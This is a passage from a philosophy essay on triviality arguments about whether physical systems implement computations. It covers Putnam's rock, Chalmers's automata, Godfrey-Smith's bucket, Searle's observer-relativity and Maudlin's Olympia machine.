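| B | [2, 1], [4, 1], [6, 1], … | [3, 1], [5, 1], [7, 1], …, which are all A |
| C | [1, 2], [3, 2], [5, 2], … | [2, 2], [4, 2], [6, 2], …, which are all D |
| D | [2, 2], [4, 2], [6, 2], … | [3, 2], [5, 2], [7, 2], …, which are all C |

The state [3, 2] never occurs on the actual run. But if the system were in [3, 2], which is C, the clock would advance, the dial would stay at 2, and the system would go into [4, 2], which is D. So the entry from C to D is true of the system in the strong sense, and so are the other three. If the clock had a last state, the next state would be undetermined, so Chalmers assumes a clock that never runs out of new states. He thinks most continuous systems probably contain one.

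Clocks and dials are easy to find. Chalmers suggests that patterns of radioactive decay might serve as a clock and that marks on a rock might serve as a dial, and Sprevak adds that we can put a wristwatch inside any object that lacks them. So requiring reliable transitions and true counterfactuals does not by itself defeat Putnam's argument, although Sprevak reports that many philosophers at the time assumed it did.

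Chalmers concluded that automata without inputs are unsuited to describing a mind. Each state has only one successor, so the automaton follows a single path that eventually loops, whereas a person would have gone on differently if something else had happened to them. He says a wind-up toy or a videotape could go through the same sequence of states as a person without thinking. Mark Bishop draws the opposite lesson in *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), since a digital counter can reproduce the state transitions of any machine whose inputs over a finite period are already known.

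The clock and dial no longer work once the computation has inputs. Suppose we try to make them implement the push-button lamp, starting with [1, 1] as OFF. In the table, the next state is ON if someone presses the button and OFF if nobody does. But the clock and dial go to [2, 1] whether or not anyone presses the button, and we can't assign [2, 1] to both ON and OFF.

Chalmers repairs this too by adding a third part, an input memory, which goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. It could be a strip of paper on which a pen makes a mark for each input. For the lamp, we would assign every strip recording an even number of presses to OFF and every strip recording an odd number to ON, and all four entries would be true.

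That seems harmless for the lamp, but the same argument applies to the box that always outputs 0, if the box has a dial and a paper strip. Anyone who knows how the prime-testing machine works can calculate what state it would have reached after the inputs on a given strip, and assign the strip to that state. The box then implements the prime-testing machine, although nothing in it divides one number by another. Functionalism would then imply that two people who behave alike have the same mind, provided each carries a video camera and a dial. Chalmers calls the result about the box "quite counterintuitive" but sees no way to avoid it as long as we describe computations as simple automata.

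He also gives a different argument to the same effect. A theorem about finite-state automata implies that any two with the same input and output behaviour both implement some simpler automaton with that behaviour. Suppose that when one automaton implements a simpler one, and both are enough to produce a creature's behaviour, the creature's mind depends only on the simpler one. Then any two creatures that behave alike have the same mind, because their minds depend on the same automaton. To avoid this conclusion, a functionalist has to reject either that supposition or the idea that minds depend on finite-state automata, and Chalmers rejects the second.

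### States made of parts

On this diagnosis, the trouble with a finite-state automaton is that its states have no internal structure. "State 417" is only a name, so any physical condition can count as being in state 417. Brains and computers have many parts that affect one another, so Chalmers replaces the finite-state automaton with a combinatorial-state automaton. Its state is a list of components, such as [0, 1, 1], and its rules determine each component's next value from the current values of all the components and any inputs. To implement it, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and the regions must affect one another as the rules require.

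An automaton with ten components, each of which can be 0 or 1, has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible total states. If we treated each total state as a single state with no internal structure and left out the inputs, any rock with a clock and a dial would implement the automaton. But to implement it as a combinatorial-state automaton, the rock would need ten separate regions that could be in any of the 1,024 combinations, and each combination would have to lead to the right value in every region. That makes 1,024 × 10, or 10,240, requirements, and a short run tests only a few of them.

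Suppose one of the rules is that the first component takes the value the tenth had at the previous step. A clock in the first region could produce the right sequence of 0s and 1s for one run. But if someone changed the tenth region from 0 to 1 and changed nothing else, the first region would have to become 1 at the next step to follow the rule, but the clock would continue as before.

Chalmers calculated the odds for a much larger case, with a thousand components that can each take ten values. For ten two-valued components, the same reasoning gives the chance that an arbitrary set of transitions would match a given table as one in 1,024^1,024, a number with more than three thousand digits. This figure is less decisive than it looks because it assumes the physical states were picked without looking at how the system behaves, whereas Putnam looks first and picks the states to fit.

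Chalmers requires each component of a state to correspond to a separate physical region. Without this requirement, we could take a clock and dial that implement a simple automaton with states numbered 0 to 1,023, write each number as ten binary digits, and treat each digit as a component. The third component would be 1 whenever the third digit is 1, which is true in 512 of the states. All the rules would hold, but the ten components would be ten ways of classifying one undivided thing. The requirement rules this out, but it also makes Chalmers's condition for implementation somewhat too strict. In a computer with virtual memory, the value of a single variable may be in different places at different times, depending on where there is free space, and we still want to say that the computer implements the program.

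Chalmers also found that Putnam's trick can still succeed in principle. If every region recorded the complete past of all the regions, each region's state would identify the whole history, and we could assign values to those states to fit the computation. It would not be enough for each region to record only its own past. With three regions, the records would triple in length at every step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long after a hundred steps. With ten regions, they would be 10¹⁰⁰ times as long. No real object works like this, but Chalmers thinks that even a system that did would not implement the computation, and that his definition therefore needs a further condition. He suggests requiring a single uniform mechanism behind each transition, but admits that he doesn't know how to spell this out.

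Sprevak doubts that combinatorial-state automata can represent every other kind of computer, as Chalmers wants them to. In a Turing machine, the head controls what happens and the tape holds the data. Chalmers translates the machine into a single list of the states of the head and of each square on the tape. The list doesn't distinguish control from data, so a system could satisfy the translation without having anything that works like a head and a tape. We could mark some components as control and others as data, but other architectures involve different distinctions, and Sprevak argues that one formalism can't accommodate them all without becoming a patchwork. This is a good objection to the claim of generality, but it weakens Chalmers's reply to Putnam less, because extra conditions for particular machines would make the translation even harder for a rock to satisfy.

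### A bucket that sells Coke

In 2009 Peter Godfrey-Smith published a triviality argument designed to withstand these replies. Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* illustrates it with a vending machine that accepts 5-cent and 10-cent coins and sells Coke for 15 cents. The machine has three states: empty, 5 cents in and 10 cents in. The argument replaces the machine with a bucket of water. Each coin dropped in puts the water in a new physical state that depends on all the earlier coins, and makes ripples different from any before. A device at the surface detects the ripples and delivers whatever output the designer has assigned to them.

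| Coins dropped so far | State of the water | Assigned to | Device delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | P₁ | empty | nothing |
| 5c | P₂ | 5 cents in | nothing |
| 10c | P₃ | 10 cents in | nothing |
| 5c, 5c | P₄ | 10 cents in | nothing |
| 5c, 10c | P₅ | empty | Coke |
| 10c, 5c | P₆ | empty | Coke |
| 10c, 10c | P₇ | empty | Coke and 5c change |

The table covers every sequence of coins, including those nobody will drop, so the bucket satisfies the counterfactuals that Putnam's rock did not. The bucket also needs no separate recorder, because the water's own condition records the coins. Godfrey-Smith argues that almost any sufficiently complex object could be made to behave like an intelligent agent in this way, by changing only the layer that connects it to its surroundings, as the retina connects a person to light.

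The example makes generous assumptions. The coins have to be nearly identical and dropped in the same way, because otherwise the ripples would vary and the bucket would fail Chalmers's test of reliability. The designer must also know in advance what ripples every sequence of coins will cause, so one might say that the designer has already done the vending machine's work. But the device itself keeps no count of the money. It responds only to the latest ripples, and the water makes those depend on the earlier coins.

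According to Schiller, Godfrey-Smith's argument against combinatorial-state automata has almost the same structure. We divide the water into regions and group the conditions of each region separately. Chalmers can answer that he requires the parts to vary independently. A condition of the left half that counts as 1 should then have the right effects in combination with *any* condition of the right half, including one that actually occurred an hour later, but nothing in the bucket ensures that it will.

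Godfrey-Smith considers this too much to ask. A person's brain changes physically over a lifetime, and we don't expect it to work properly with one part as it was in childhood and the rest as it is in old age. He is right that a system can age and still implement the same automaton, but there is a large difference of degree. A memory cell that holds a 1 at nine o'clock would work just as well with the rest of the laptop as it is at ten, while one half of the bucket might not fit with the other half as it is even a second later.

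Godfrey-Smith's own solution, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, was to require that physical states grouped as one computational state be physically similar to one another. This revives the complaint about unnatural states that Chalmers had set aside. The requirement counts against Putnam's grouping, which puts the rock's conditions at 12:00 and 12:06 together and leaves out everything in between, because there is no reason to think the rock at 12:00 was more like the rock at 12:06 than like the rock at 12:01. The different positions of a lamp's closed contact, however, resemble one another more than they resemble the open positions.

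Functionalists give something up by accepting this rule, because which states a system has then depends on physical likeness as well as role. They give up less if the rule applies only within a single system, since a relay and a child with a candle could then both implement the lamp's table even though they have almost nothing in common. But the rule also needs to specify how similar the states must be, and in what respects, because any two conditions of a rock are alike in some ways and different in others.

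Schiller proposes a test that doesn't require fixing a degree of similarity in advance. Two physical states of a system count as the same computational state only if we could swap them without changing how the system is organised or adjusting the devices that read its inputs and outputs. In the bucket, the water is in P₃ after one 10-cent coin and in P₄ after two 5-cent coins, and both are supposed to count as "10 cents in". If we swapped them, the next coin would make different ripples, and the device might deliver the wrong thing. In a real vending machine, swapping the two corresponding states would make no difference. Schiller applies the test only within one system, since nobody could swap a part of a silicon computer with a part of a computer made of tin cans and string.

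None of this has settled the matter. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) asks whether dividing states into components is enough to block triviality. It describes a result by Sutter and colleagues as essentially an even stronger triviality argument, although their paper doesn't discuss the earlier philosophical debate.

### What everything still computes

Pancomputationalism is the view that every physical system computes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions of it. On the unlimited version, which Putnam's theorem supports, every system performs every computation, or nearly every one. On the limited version, every system performs one computation or relatively few, and its objective properties determine which. Chalmers accepts only the limited version.

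Chalmers accepts that the rock implements the computation Putnam gave it. He says that most physical systems implement the two-state automaton that alternates between its states, and a rock with a clock in it does so reliably. Putnam's example therefore does little to threaten functionalism, which would be in trouble if the rock implemented an automaton complex enough for a mind.

Many people think even the limited version counts too many systems as computing. Computer scientists work hard to build machines that compute reliably, and it seems odd to say that hurricanes compute in the same sense. The claim that thinking is computation also sounds less informative if everything computes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, defenders can reply that the explanation lies in *which* computation a system performs. The shape of a key explains why it opens a particular door, even though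 everything has a shape.

It is harder to say how many computations a system performs. Gualtiero Piccinini points out that we can model a galaxy or a brain using larger or smaller spatial cells, longer or shorter time steps, and many different formalisms. If each accurate model counts as a computation the system performs, a brain performs indefinitely many at once. Neal Anderson and Piccinini also question whether the models mirror the causal structure of ordinary objects at all, since even in a computer circuit we have to ignore much of the physical activity to find the 0s and 1s.

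Defenders can accept that a system implements a large number of computations, or they can look for one description with a special status, perhaps at the most fundamental level of physics. Chalmers accepts that a system can implement several. He thinks a powerful enough computer might run two complex AI programs at once, each sufficient for a mind, and that we should then expect two minds. He therefore suggests that a mind may belong to a physical system paired with a particular automaton it implements, so the same piece of matter could have more than one mind.

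## Searle on syntax and physics, from 1990

Two years after Putnam published his proof about rocks, John Searle gave a triviality argument of his own but relied little on it. The argument appears in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), his presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association. Searle believed that his Chinese room argument had already shown that running a program isn't enough for a mind. He was now criticizing cognitivism, his name for the view that the brain is a digital computer. Someone could hold that view while agreeing that a mind needs more than a program.

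According to Searle, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor popular in the 1980s, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall had the same formal structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any that runs in the brain. Searle did not say how to find the pattern, whereas Putnam gave a method for his rock. WordStar is also a harder case than the rock's automata, because it takes inputs.

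Searle reused the address as a chapter of *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), where he strengthened the general claim. In 1990 he had written that for any program, *some* sufficiently complex object runs it under some description. One laptop is enough to make that true. In 1992 he wrote that *any* sufficiently complex object does. But he added in the same chapter that he didn't consider this a serious problem. He thought a more realistic definition of computation would require "a causal structure sufficient to warrant counterfactuals", which would exclude the wall.

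Chalmers later gave roughly the same reply to Putnam. He also found that a clock and a dial can supply the counterfactuals for automata without inputs, so Searle may have conceded the wall example too easily. But showing only that walls don't run WordStar doesn't answer Searle's main argument, which is that a machine runs a program only in relation to an observer. Searle would still say this even if only one kind of machine could run WordStar. Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, sets the wall aside and treats this argument as separate and more fundamental.

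### From symbols to observers

The deeper argument is about symbols. Turing's machines work on symbols such as 0 and 1, but anyone who opens a computer will find no digits inside, only things that people could treat as digits. These could be almost anything. Searle took examples from writers who were pleased by this freedom: voltages of 4 and 7 volts, an arrangement of cats, mice and cheese, and a group of pigeons trained to peck as a Turing machine. We can set out his reasoning in five steps:

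1. To compute is to manipulate symbols according to their form, or syntax.
2. No physical feature makes something a symbol, or makes two things the same symbol.
3. Something is a symbol only in relation to an agent who uses it or treats it as one.
4. So people assign computations to physical systems, and nobody could discover a computation in one.
5. So nothing is a digital computer just because of its physics, and that includes the brain.

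Two examples illustrate step 2. The digit 3 may be ink, chalk or a row of magnetised spots, and these share no physical feature that other marks lack. The same shape can also be different symbols, as with P, which is one letter in English and another in Greek, where it stands for an r sound.

In his summary, Searle presents step 3 as a consequence of step 2. The list separates them because someone might accept that physics doesn't define symbols and still deny that symbols need an agent. Searle also considered a description of computers that avoids the word "symbol", in which a computer is just a system with distinct physical states that follow one another in a certain order, and 0s and 1s are shorthand for those states. He answered that a physical state is a computational state only relative to a role, function or interpretation that somebody assigns to it. This restates step 3 for states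 without giving a new reason to believe it.

Searle thought the question "Is the brain a computer?" had no clear sense, any more than asking whether the brain is an abacus or a book, so he didn't conclude that the brain is not a computer. If the question means "Can we describe the brain as computing?", the answer is trivially yes, and if it means "Does the brain compute intrinsically?", the answer is trivially no. He allowed one exception, for a conscious person who deliberately works through a computation. So for Searle, someone who carries out the BASIC countdown with a pencil is computing regardless of how anyone else interprets it, while a laptop running the same three lines is computing only for its users.

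### Bathtubs, chairs and money

Searle calls a feature intrinsic if it exists independently of any observer, and observer-relative if it exists only relative to some outside observer or user. A bathtub's mass is intrinsic, because it would stay the same if we all died. Its being a bathtub is observer-relative, because that depends on people who use it for washing. His other examples of observer-relative features include being a chair and being a nice day for a picnic. A rock shaped like a chair doesn't function as a chair until someone uses it or regards it as one.

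Money works the same way. Searle distinguished brute facts, which concern the physical world, from institutional facts (Quillette, 2025). It is a brute fact that a five-dollar bill consists of paper and ink, but an institutional fact that it is worth five dollars, because its value depends on people who have and accept a system of money.

This doesn't make such facts a matter of opinion. A shopkeeper who sincerely takes a forged bill for money is still wrong. Searle distinguished between two senses of "objective", a distinction the philosopher Thomas Nagel singled out as very important when he reviewed the 1992 book for The New York Review of Books. A *claim* is objective if its truth doesn't depend on the prejudices or feelings of the person who makes it, while a *thing* is objective if its existence doesn't depend on minds. Money depends on minds for its existence, but claims about money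 can still be objective. In the same way, someone who thinks the office computer is running WordStar may be mistaken, even if Searle is right about computation.

The assignments aren't arbitrary either. Some objects are easier to sit on than others, and Preston reports that Searle later said you can't use just any piece of circuitry as a logic gate. Searle's remark that 0s and 1s exist only "in the eyes of the beholder" makes his position sound more permissive than it was.

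Searle's test for what is intrinsic needs repair. Hershfield (1998), in *Cognitivism and Explanatory Relativity*, points out that if all observers ceased to exist, beliefs would too, yet Searle counts beliefs as intrinsic. Hershfield suspects that this is only a technical difficulty. One could ask instead whether a feature depends on someone's attitude towards it. A pain needs somebody to feel it, but nobody has to regard it as a pain, whereas a bill stops being money if everyone stops treating it as money.

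### A reader inside the brain

Searle next argued that a brain, unlike a computer from a shop, has no user to interpret symbols. The vision theorist David Marr had described seeing as a process that turns a flat pattern on the retina into a three-dimensional description of the world. Searle asked who reads the description. If some part of the brain does, that part must understand what it reads. The theory has then put a homunculus, or little man, inside the head, and his mind needs explaining too.

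The philosopher Daniel Dennett had proposed to get rid of the little man by dividing his job into smaller and smaller jobs. Searle illustrates the idea with a machine that multiplies six by eight by adding six to itself seven times. To add, it first converts the numbers to binary, and at the lowest level it only prints a zero or erases a one. Each job takes less intelligence than the one before, until a switch can do it and no little man is needed. Searle objects that a switch only has two positions, and that someone must still take one of them as zero.

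The biologist John Maynard Smith, who debated the matter with Searle in The New York Review of Books in 1990, imagined a computer that drives a car, which engineers could not yet build. Its program would have to pick out the patterns on a screen that correspond to a car approaching on the wrong side of the road. Once it had done so, making the computer slam on the brakes would be trivial, and no homunculus would have to read anything.

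This seems to me the right kind of answer. Searle could still say that only the engineers make the process a *recognition* of an oncoming car and that the rest is electricity. But he would be assuming step 3, since only someone who already believes that symbols need a reader would expect to find one in the brain.

### Whether a program explains anything

Searle's other supporting point is that 0s and 1s as such have no causal powers, and that a running program has none beyond those of the physical states that carry it out. This was his reply to cognitivists, who hope to explain thinking by finding the brain's programs. He saw an obvious difficulty, because people often explain a machine's behavior by naming its program. They may say that a key had a certain effect because the machine was running the text editor vi and not emacs. Searle thought such explanations rely on what the programmer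 intended. He compared them to explaining that a book begins with a remark about happy families because it is *Anna Karenina* and not *The Brothers Karamazov*.

Nobody programmed the brain, so a pattern in it that matched a program would not explain anything in this way. Searle gave two comparisons. In a 1959 paper, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues explained a frog's vision by describing its nerve fibres and what makes each of them fire. No one complained that they had found only the hardware and still needed to find the frog's program. Similarly, no one thinks that typewriters work by running word processors, even though a word processor simulates a typewriter very well.

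The typewriter example shows that simulating a thing isn't enough to explain it, but not that patterns never explain anything. "The lamp went dark because someone pressed the button while it was on" is a good explanation of the push-button lamp, whether a relay or a microchip does the switching, and it doesn't mention a designer. Searle discussed a similar case, computers that fly aeroplanes. He accepted that physically different machines could fly the same plane because they share certain patterns, but said the patterns carry information only because people encode it in them. Yet the plane stays in the air because of how those patterns affect the controls, and it would go on flying for a while even if everyone who understood the encoding died after take-off.

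Hershfield concedes more to Searle. He says that once we know how a sleeping pill's chemicals act on the nerves, being told that the pill is soporific teaches us nothing more about how it works. But he thinks a brain's syntactic properties could be features of its structure that scientists could identify without first knowing what they cause, and that such features could have effects of their own.

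Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, notes that Searle's point about causes depends on the main argument. Searle denies that 0s and 1s have causal powers because he thinks they exist only for a beholder. His further claim that brains don't process information also depends on the main argument. If step 3 is wrong, both claims lose their support.

### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

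Endicott complains that Searle uses "intrinsic" in three ways. A feature may be intrinsic to physics because:

- lower-level physical facts determine it;
- we can define it in physical terms; or
- it is real, and not merely "as if" or observer-relative.

A feature can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. Nobody could define "parasite" in the vocabulary of physics, since tapeworms and mistletoe share no distinctive physical make-up. But tapeworms were parasites long before any biologist classified them as parasites. Step 2 of Searle's argument is about definition and his conclusion is about what is real, so he needs a further reason to get from one to the other.

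Many cognitivists would also say that physical facts *determine* what a system computes, even though computing isn't defined in physical terms. On this view, two physically identical systems must perform the same computations. Searle denies this, but his denial doesn't follow from the fact that computing isn't defined physically. Endicott concludes that Searle's key premises need further support.

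White, in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, finds similar cases throughout science. To predict how an ice cube will melt, physicists use quantities such as temperature, which group molecular arrangements together. People chose those groupings, and different ones might yield no useful law, but the ice melts whether or not anyone has chosen a grouping.

White's other example, the genetic code, is closer to syntax. A cell builds proteins by reading the letters of a genetic sequence in threes. If it starts at the first letter of AUGGCC, it gets AUG and GCC, which stand for the amino acids methionine and alanine. If it starts one letter later, the first group is UGG, which stands for tryptophan. White accepts that the pairing of triplets with amino acids is somewhat arbitrary, since it may have begun by accident and persisted because a standard scheme was useful. But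 where a cell starts reading doesn't depend on a biologist's choice.

Searle could answer without contradiction that "reading" and "stand for" are metaphors here and that only chemistry is happening. But the division into threes affects which protein the cell builds, so at least this much of what looks like syntax does not need an agent.

Searle's own theory of consciousness is another reason to doubt the general inference. As Nagel explains in The New York Review of Books, Searle holds that consciousness is a real feature of the brain that can't be reduced to anything we could describe from the outside. So he can't believe that everything we can't describe in terms of particles and forces depends on an observer, and he must think there is something special about symbols.

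### Speeds, words and labels

Another objection is that Searle's reasoning about the wall would also undermine some sound concepts, such as speed. A parked car is at rest relative to the road but moves at about 30 kilometres a second relative to the sun, and it has other speeds in other frames of reference. Once we specify the frame, the car's speed is a plain fact. By Searle's reasoning, though, the car's many speeds would make its motion a matter of interpretation.

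A word's meaning similarly depends on the language. "Gift" means a present in English and poison in German, and someone could invent a language in which it means "Tuesday", but it doesn't follow that "gift" means everything. By analogy, implementation could be a relation between three things: a physical system, a computation and a mapping. Someone may have to choose which mapping to consider, but they don't decide whether the system implements the computation under that mapping.

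If we leave out the mapping, even a personal computer doesn't run any programs. A lit push-button lamp is in the state ON under one labelling and OFF under another. If a system is in every state an observer could see it as being in, the lit lamp is both ON and OFF. But an automaton can be in only one state at a time, so the lamp would not be implementing the table. The same reasoning applies to WordStar on a PC.

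Searle can avoid this result by saying that a state needs an actual assignment, not just a possible one. The comparison with motion is harder for him to answer, because it shows that something can be relative without being relative to a person. The comparison with meaning may help him. "Gift" means a present because English speakers use it that way, and Searle holds that words have meaning only through the minds of the people who use them. He could therefore say that a mapping is more like a language than a frame of reference.

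### Who chose the labels

Preston develops Searle's position in roughly this direction. He argues that what a machine computes depends on somebody having stipulated, at some time, which electrical states would count as 0 and which as 1. He calls this assignment-dependence. He thinks "observer-relative" is the wrong term, since neither watching the machine nor what anyone now thinks about it makes a difference to what it computes.

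Preston compares computation to currency. Whether a piece of metal is currency has an objective answer, but the answer depends on whether someone with the right authority once gave that status to such pieces. Two countries could give different values to notes of the same design. So on Preston's view computers literally compute, but natural science could not discover that they do. Scientists who describe living cells as computing are extending the concept, perhaps for good reasons, and haven't found in nature the same activity that our machines perform.

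Endicott objected that some ways of treating things are simply correct, as when we treat the people at a conference as adults rather than children. Preston agrees, but replies that labeling voltages is different, because engineers could have swapped 0 and 1 and neither choice would have been more correct.

This is the most defensible version of Searle's view. It explains how someone can be wrong about what a computer is running, and it implies that the wall isn't running a program, since nobody ever labelled its molecules. Preston also says that the natural sciences have nothing comparable, which is less clear. Physicists call the electron's charge negative and the proton's positive only by convention. If they had swapped the labels, electrons would still repel one another. The convention settles what we call the charge, and Preston needs to show that assigning 0 and 1 does more than name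 physical states.

One of his reasons is that without an assignment we couldn't recognise what a machine does as computation. That may be true, but it concerns our knowledge rather than what the machine does. Suppose lightning turned a heap of sand and metal into an exact copy of a laptop with WordStar in its memory. No one would have assigned anything to its voltages, so Preston would have to say that it wasn't a computer, even though anyone could use it to write a letter.

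### Chairs and pumps

The argument therefore depends on step 3, that symbols need an agent, which Searle can't derive from step 2. He could still defend step 3 directly by arguing that a computer is like a chair, but his opponents think it is more like a pump. Searle himself says that hearts really pump blood, whatever anyone calls it, and Preston adds that being a pump is a functional property, which nobody has shown to be reducible to physics.

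Searle distinguished computers from carburettors and thermostats by how we define them. We define carburettors and thermostats by the physical effects they produce, so nobody says that you can make a carburettor out of pigeons. We define computers by the assignment of 0s and 1s, so you can make one out of pigeons. But the pigeons have to be trained to peck in the right order, each responding correctly to what the others have done. The pigeons and a silicon chip have in common the way their parts affect one another. This pattern of effects is more abstract than mixing petrol with air, but observers don't create it by describing it.

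Searle accepted much of this. He said we might well discover in his brain a pattern of events that matched the vi program, and he was willing to suppose that the pattern had the right causal connections and supported the right counterfactuals. He insisted only that *computing* also requires an agent's interpretation. In a 2014 article that New Savanna (2017) quotes, he still held that the computation in a computer depends on observers, although the electronic changes do not. Others defended this view in 2026.

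Searle was less consistent about what the agent has to do. In his letter to The New York Review of Books, he wrote that an object is a symbol only if some agent uses it, *or could use it*, as a symbol. Whether anyone is using a flat rock as a seat depends on people, but whether someone of ordinary size *could* sit on it depends on its height and shape, which it had before there were any people. If being usable is enough, physical facts can determine whether something is a computer. Maynard Smith made a related point in his reply, that a computer can simulate digestion but you can't use a digestive tract to simulate an aeroplane.

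If Searle insists that computation requires actual use, functionalists can concede the word "computation" and say that minds depend on the causal pattern, which by his own account is there to be discovered. Whether someone is in pain would then not depend on anyone's interpretation. Searle would still deny that the pattern is enough for pain, because he thinks consciousness requires causal powers equivalent to the brain's, just as digestion requires more than a model of a stomach. He may be right, but that is a claim about what causes consciousness, and he could make it even if symbols did not depend on an observer.

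## Recorded runs and unused parts, 1989 to 2008

Chalmers's reply to Putnam implies that whether a system is running a program depends partly on events that never happen. This is easier to accept for a lamp than for pain. Suppose a machine has a toothache from 12:05 to 12:10 because it is running a certain program. On Chalmers's account, it has the toothache partly because of what it would have done with inputs it never received. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, had already used this oddity to argue that no computational theory of consciousness can be right.

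### The laziest machine

Maudlin asks how little physical activity a machine needs in order to run a program. He doesn't care what the machine is made of. He can't understand how pulses of water in pipes could give rise to a toothache, but he understands no better how impulses in neurons do. He requires the machine's states and the changes between them to be physically real, which rules out tricks such as saying that a rock on a table is in one state from 12:00 to 12:01 and in another for the next minute.

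He starts with Klara, a Turing machine that already runs the program. The machine may be clockwork as large as the solar system. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each full or empty, and the machine reads a trough by lowering a float into it.

A program for a mind would be immense, so this example uses a tiny one. It moves along the row of troughs, draining each full one and filling each empty one. If the troughs start as full, empty, full, Klara leaves them as empty, full, empty.

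Anyone who knows this in advance can build something much simpler to do the same job. An arm with a hose travels from left to right. At the first trough it knocks a rod that pulls out the drain plug, at the second it lets water run in, and at the third it knocks another rod. (A longer program may return to the same trough several times. Maudlin then puts a duplicate trough at each place in the row where the arm will need one, and joins the duplicates with pipes so that they fill and empty together.)

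The arm does to this tape exactly what Klara did, but it would leave the troughs empty, full, empty whatever they had contained. Maudlin considers this as trivial as a computation can be, and thinks no computationalist would want to say it could be enough for a toothache.

To supply what the arm lacks, he adds a float to each trough. A latch holds the float at the level the water will have when the arm arrives on the expected run, and the arm releases the latch as it passes. The float stays where it is if the water is at the expected level. Otherwise it rises or sinks and pulls a chain, which removes a block of wood from the gears of a copy of Klara. The copy is already in the state Klara would have reached at that step, and it takes over while another chain stops the arm. Our three troughs need three copies, plus a fourth to carry on after the arm reaches the end. Maudlin calls the whole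 device Olympia, after the automaton in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *The Sandman*.

| Tape at the start | What happens | Tape at the end |
|---|---|---|
| full, empty, full | the arm does everything | empty, full, empty |
| empty, empty, full | the first float sinks and the first copy takes over | full, full, empty |
| full, full, full | the arm drains one trough, then the second float rises and the second copy takes over | empty, empty, empty |
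| full, empty, empty | the arm deals with two troughs, then the third float sinks and the third copy takes over | empty, full, full |

Olympia gives the right result for these tapes and every other, so it satisfies all the counterfactuals and is running the program. But on the tape in the first row, no copy of Klara moves during the arm's trip. The chains hang slack, and the gears don't have to touch.

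### A strip of metal between the gears

Now suppose that the program is one that, according to a computational theory, gives a toothache to whatever runs it on the right tape. Maudlin argues that three claims can't all be true:

1. Anything that runs the program on that tape has the toothache.
2. Nothing has a toothache if the only computation it performs is a trivial one, like the arm's.
3. Two systems that go through exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences during it.

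The first claim implies that Olympia has a toothache, and the second implies that the arm on its own does not. But the same things happen in both cases, so the third claim implies that both have the toothache or neither does. Maudlin thinks that a computationalist can't give up the first claim and would lose the core of the theory by giving up the second. The only option left is to give up the third, but he thinks we have good reason to believe it, since stimulating part of a brain can immediately cause a pain.

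Maudlin then makes the change smaller, since removing a solar system's worth of clockwork might seem too big a change to ignore. Someone slips a thin strip of metal between the gears of each copy. If a block came out, the gears would now jam on the strip, so Olympia no longer runs the program and the toothache ends, although the strips touch nothing. In another version, the chains rust a little more with each run until they are too weak to pull out the blocks. Olympia then feels nothing, although no run has ever pulled a chain.

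A computationalist might answer that if the counterfactuals differ, the activity differs too. Maudlin replies with a pinball table. A ball launched in a certain way always takes the same path. If we remove pins it never comes near, the ball would behave differently after a different launch, but on this launch it moves as before, and a physicist would explain its path in the same way.

He then applies the point to brains. He imagines two identical, perfect recordings of every neuron in someone's brain, between which the person lost a connection that was idle both times. Any researcher would infer that the person had the same experience twice. Maudlin says the computationalist has to allow that the person may have been conscious only the first time. This doesn't follow for a single connection, because a functionalist can say that the program that matters for experience is coarse enough that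 a brain still implements it after small losses. But the problem returns if enough idle connections are lost.

The third claim is less secure than Maudlin makes it look, because a system's activity is only part of its physical condition. *Counterfactual computational vehicles of consciousness* (2006), a conference talk, points out that computational states that differ in their counterfactual properties must also differ in some actual ones. The rusted chain is weaker metal than the sound one, and the strips are physically present between the gears. A computationalist can therefore reject the third claim and still hold that experience depends only on physical things, some of which happen to be inactive. The talk also defends appeals to what would have happened as a normal part of physical explanation.

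Maudlin considered this solution and thought it didn't help, because it doesn't explain how a strip that affects nothing could matter. Some properties do depend on parts that are never used. A car with a spare wheel in the boot is ready for a puncture throughout a journey, even if it never has one, and it stops being ready if someone steals the wheel. But a toothache seems quite unlike readiness, because it is something going on at the time.

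Intelligence is more like readiness than a tickle is, and Maudlin admits that it more plausibly depends on counterfactuals. He still finds it absurd that Olympia could solve a problem intelligently with the strips out and stupidly with them in, when the arm makes the same movements. This seems less absurd than he suggests, because we often judge whether someone understood a question partly by how they would have answered a slightly different one.

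### Deleting the paths not taken

One of Chalmers's complaints was that Putnam had matched only a trace of the automaton. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, accepts this but argues that he needs only a trace. His example is a machine that Turing described in 1950, a wheel with three positions that moves to the next position every second unless someone puts on a brake. The machine's table has six entries, one for each position with the brake on and one for each with it off. If we know that the wheel starts at position 1 and that the brake will stay off, we know that the wheel will go 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, and that the three entries for the brake being on will never apply. Putnam's method can match this sequence to the states of a counter, such as a car's odometer, or to the states of a rock.

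Bishop then considers a robot whose program is supposed to give it experiences from when it is switched on until it is switched off. During that time its sensors deliver one particular series of inputs, so its computer goes through one particular series of states. Every open system goes through a series of states that we can map onto the computer's. So if going through the computer's series is enough for the robot's experiences, every open system has them. Every open system would also have the experiences of every other such robot, since the mapping works for any series of states. Bishop takes this panpsychism, the view that all matter has experience, as a reason to reject functionalism.

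Chalmers would deny that a trace is enough. Bishop argues that it is by adapting an argument from Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) about replacing a person's neurons with silicon chips a few at a time. If the fully silicon system had no experience, experience must either vanish at a single replacement or fade gradually. It would be bizarre for one chip to make all the difference. If experience faded, someone halfway through would see a tepid pink while insisting that it was bright red, even though their reasoning was sound. Chalmers found both so implausible that he expected the silicon system to have experiences like the person's.

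In Bishop's version, a robot keeps looking at a red square and reporting its colour. Bishop deletes the paths in its program that the robot does not take, one at a time, until the program has no branches left. The robot gives the same reports at every stage. If the first robot sees red and the last sees nothing, then deleting instructions that the robot was never going to use must have changed its experience at some stage. Bishop finds this incredible and concludes that the last robot sees red too.

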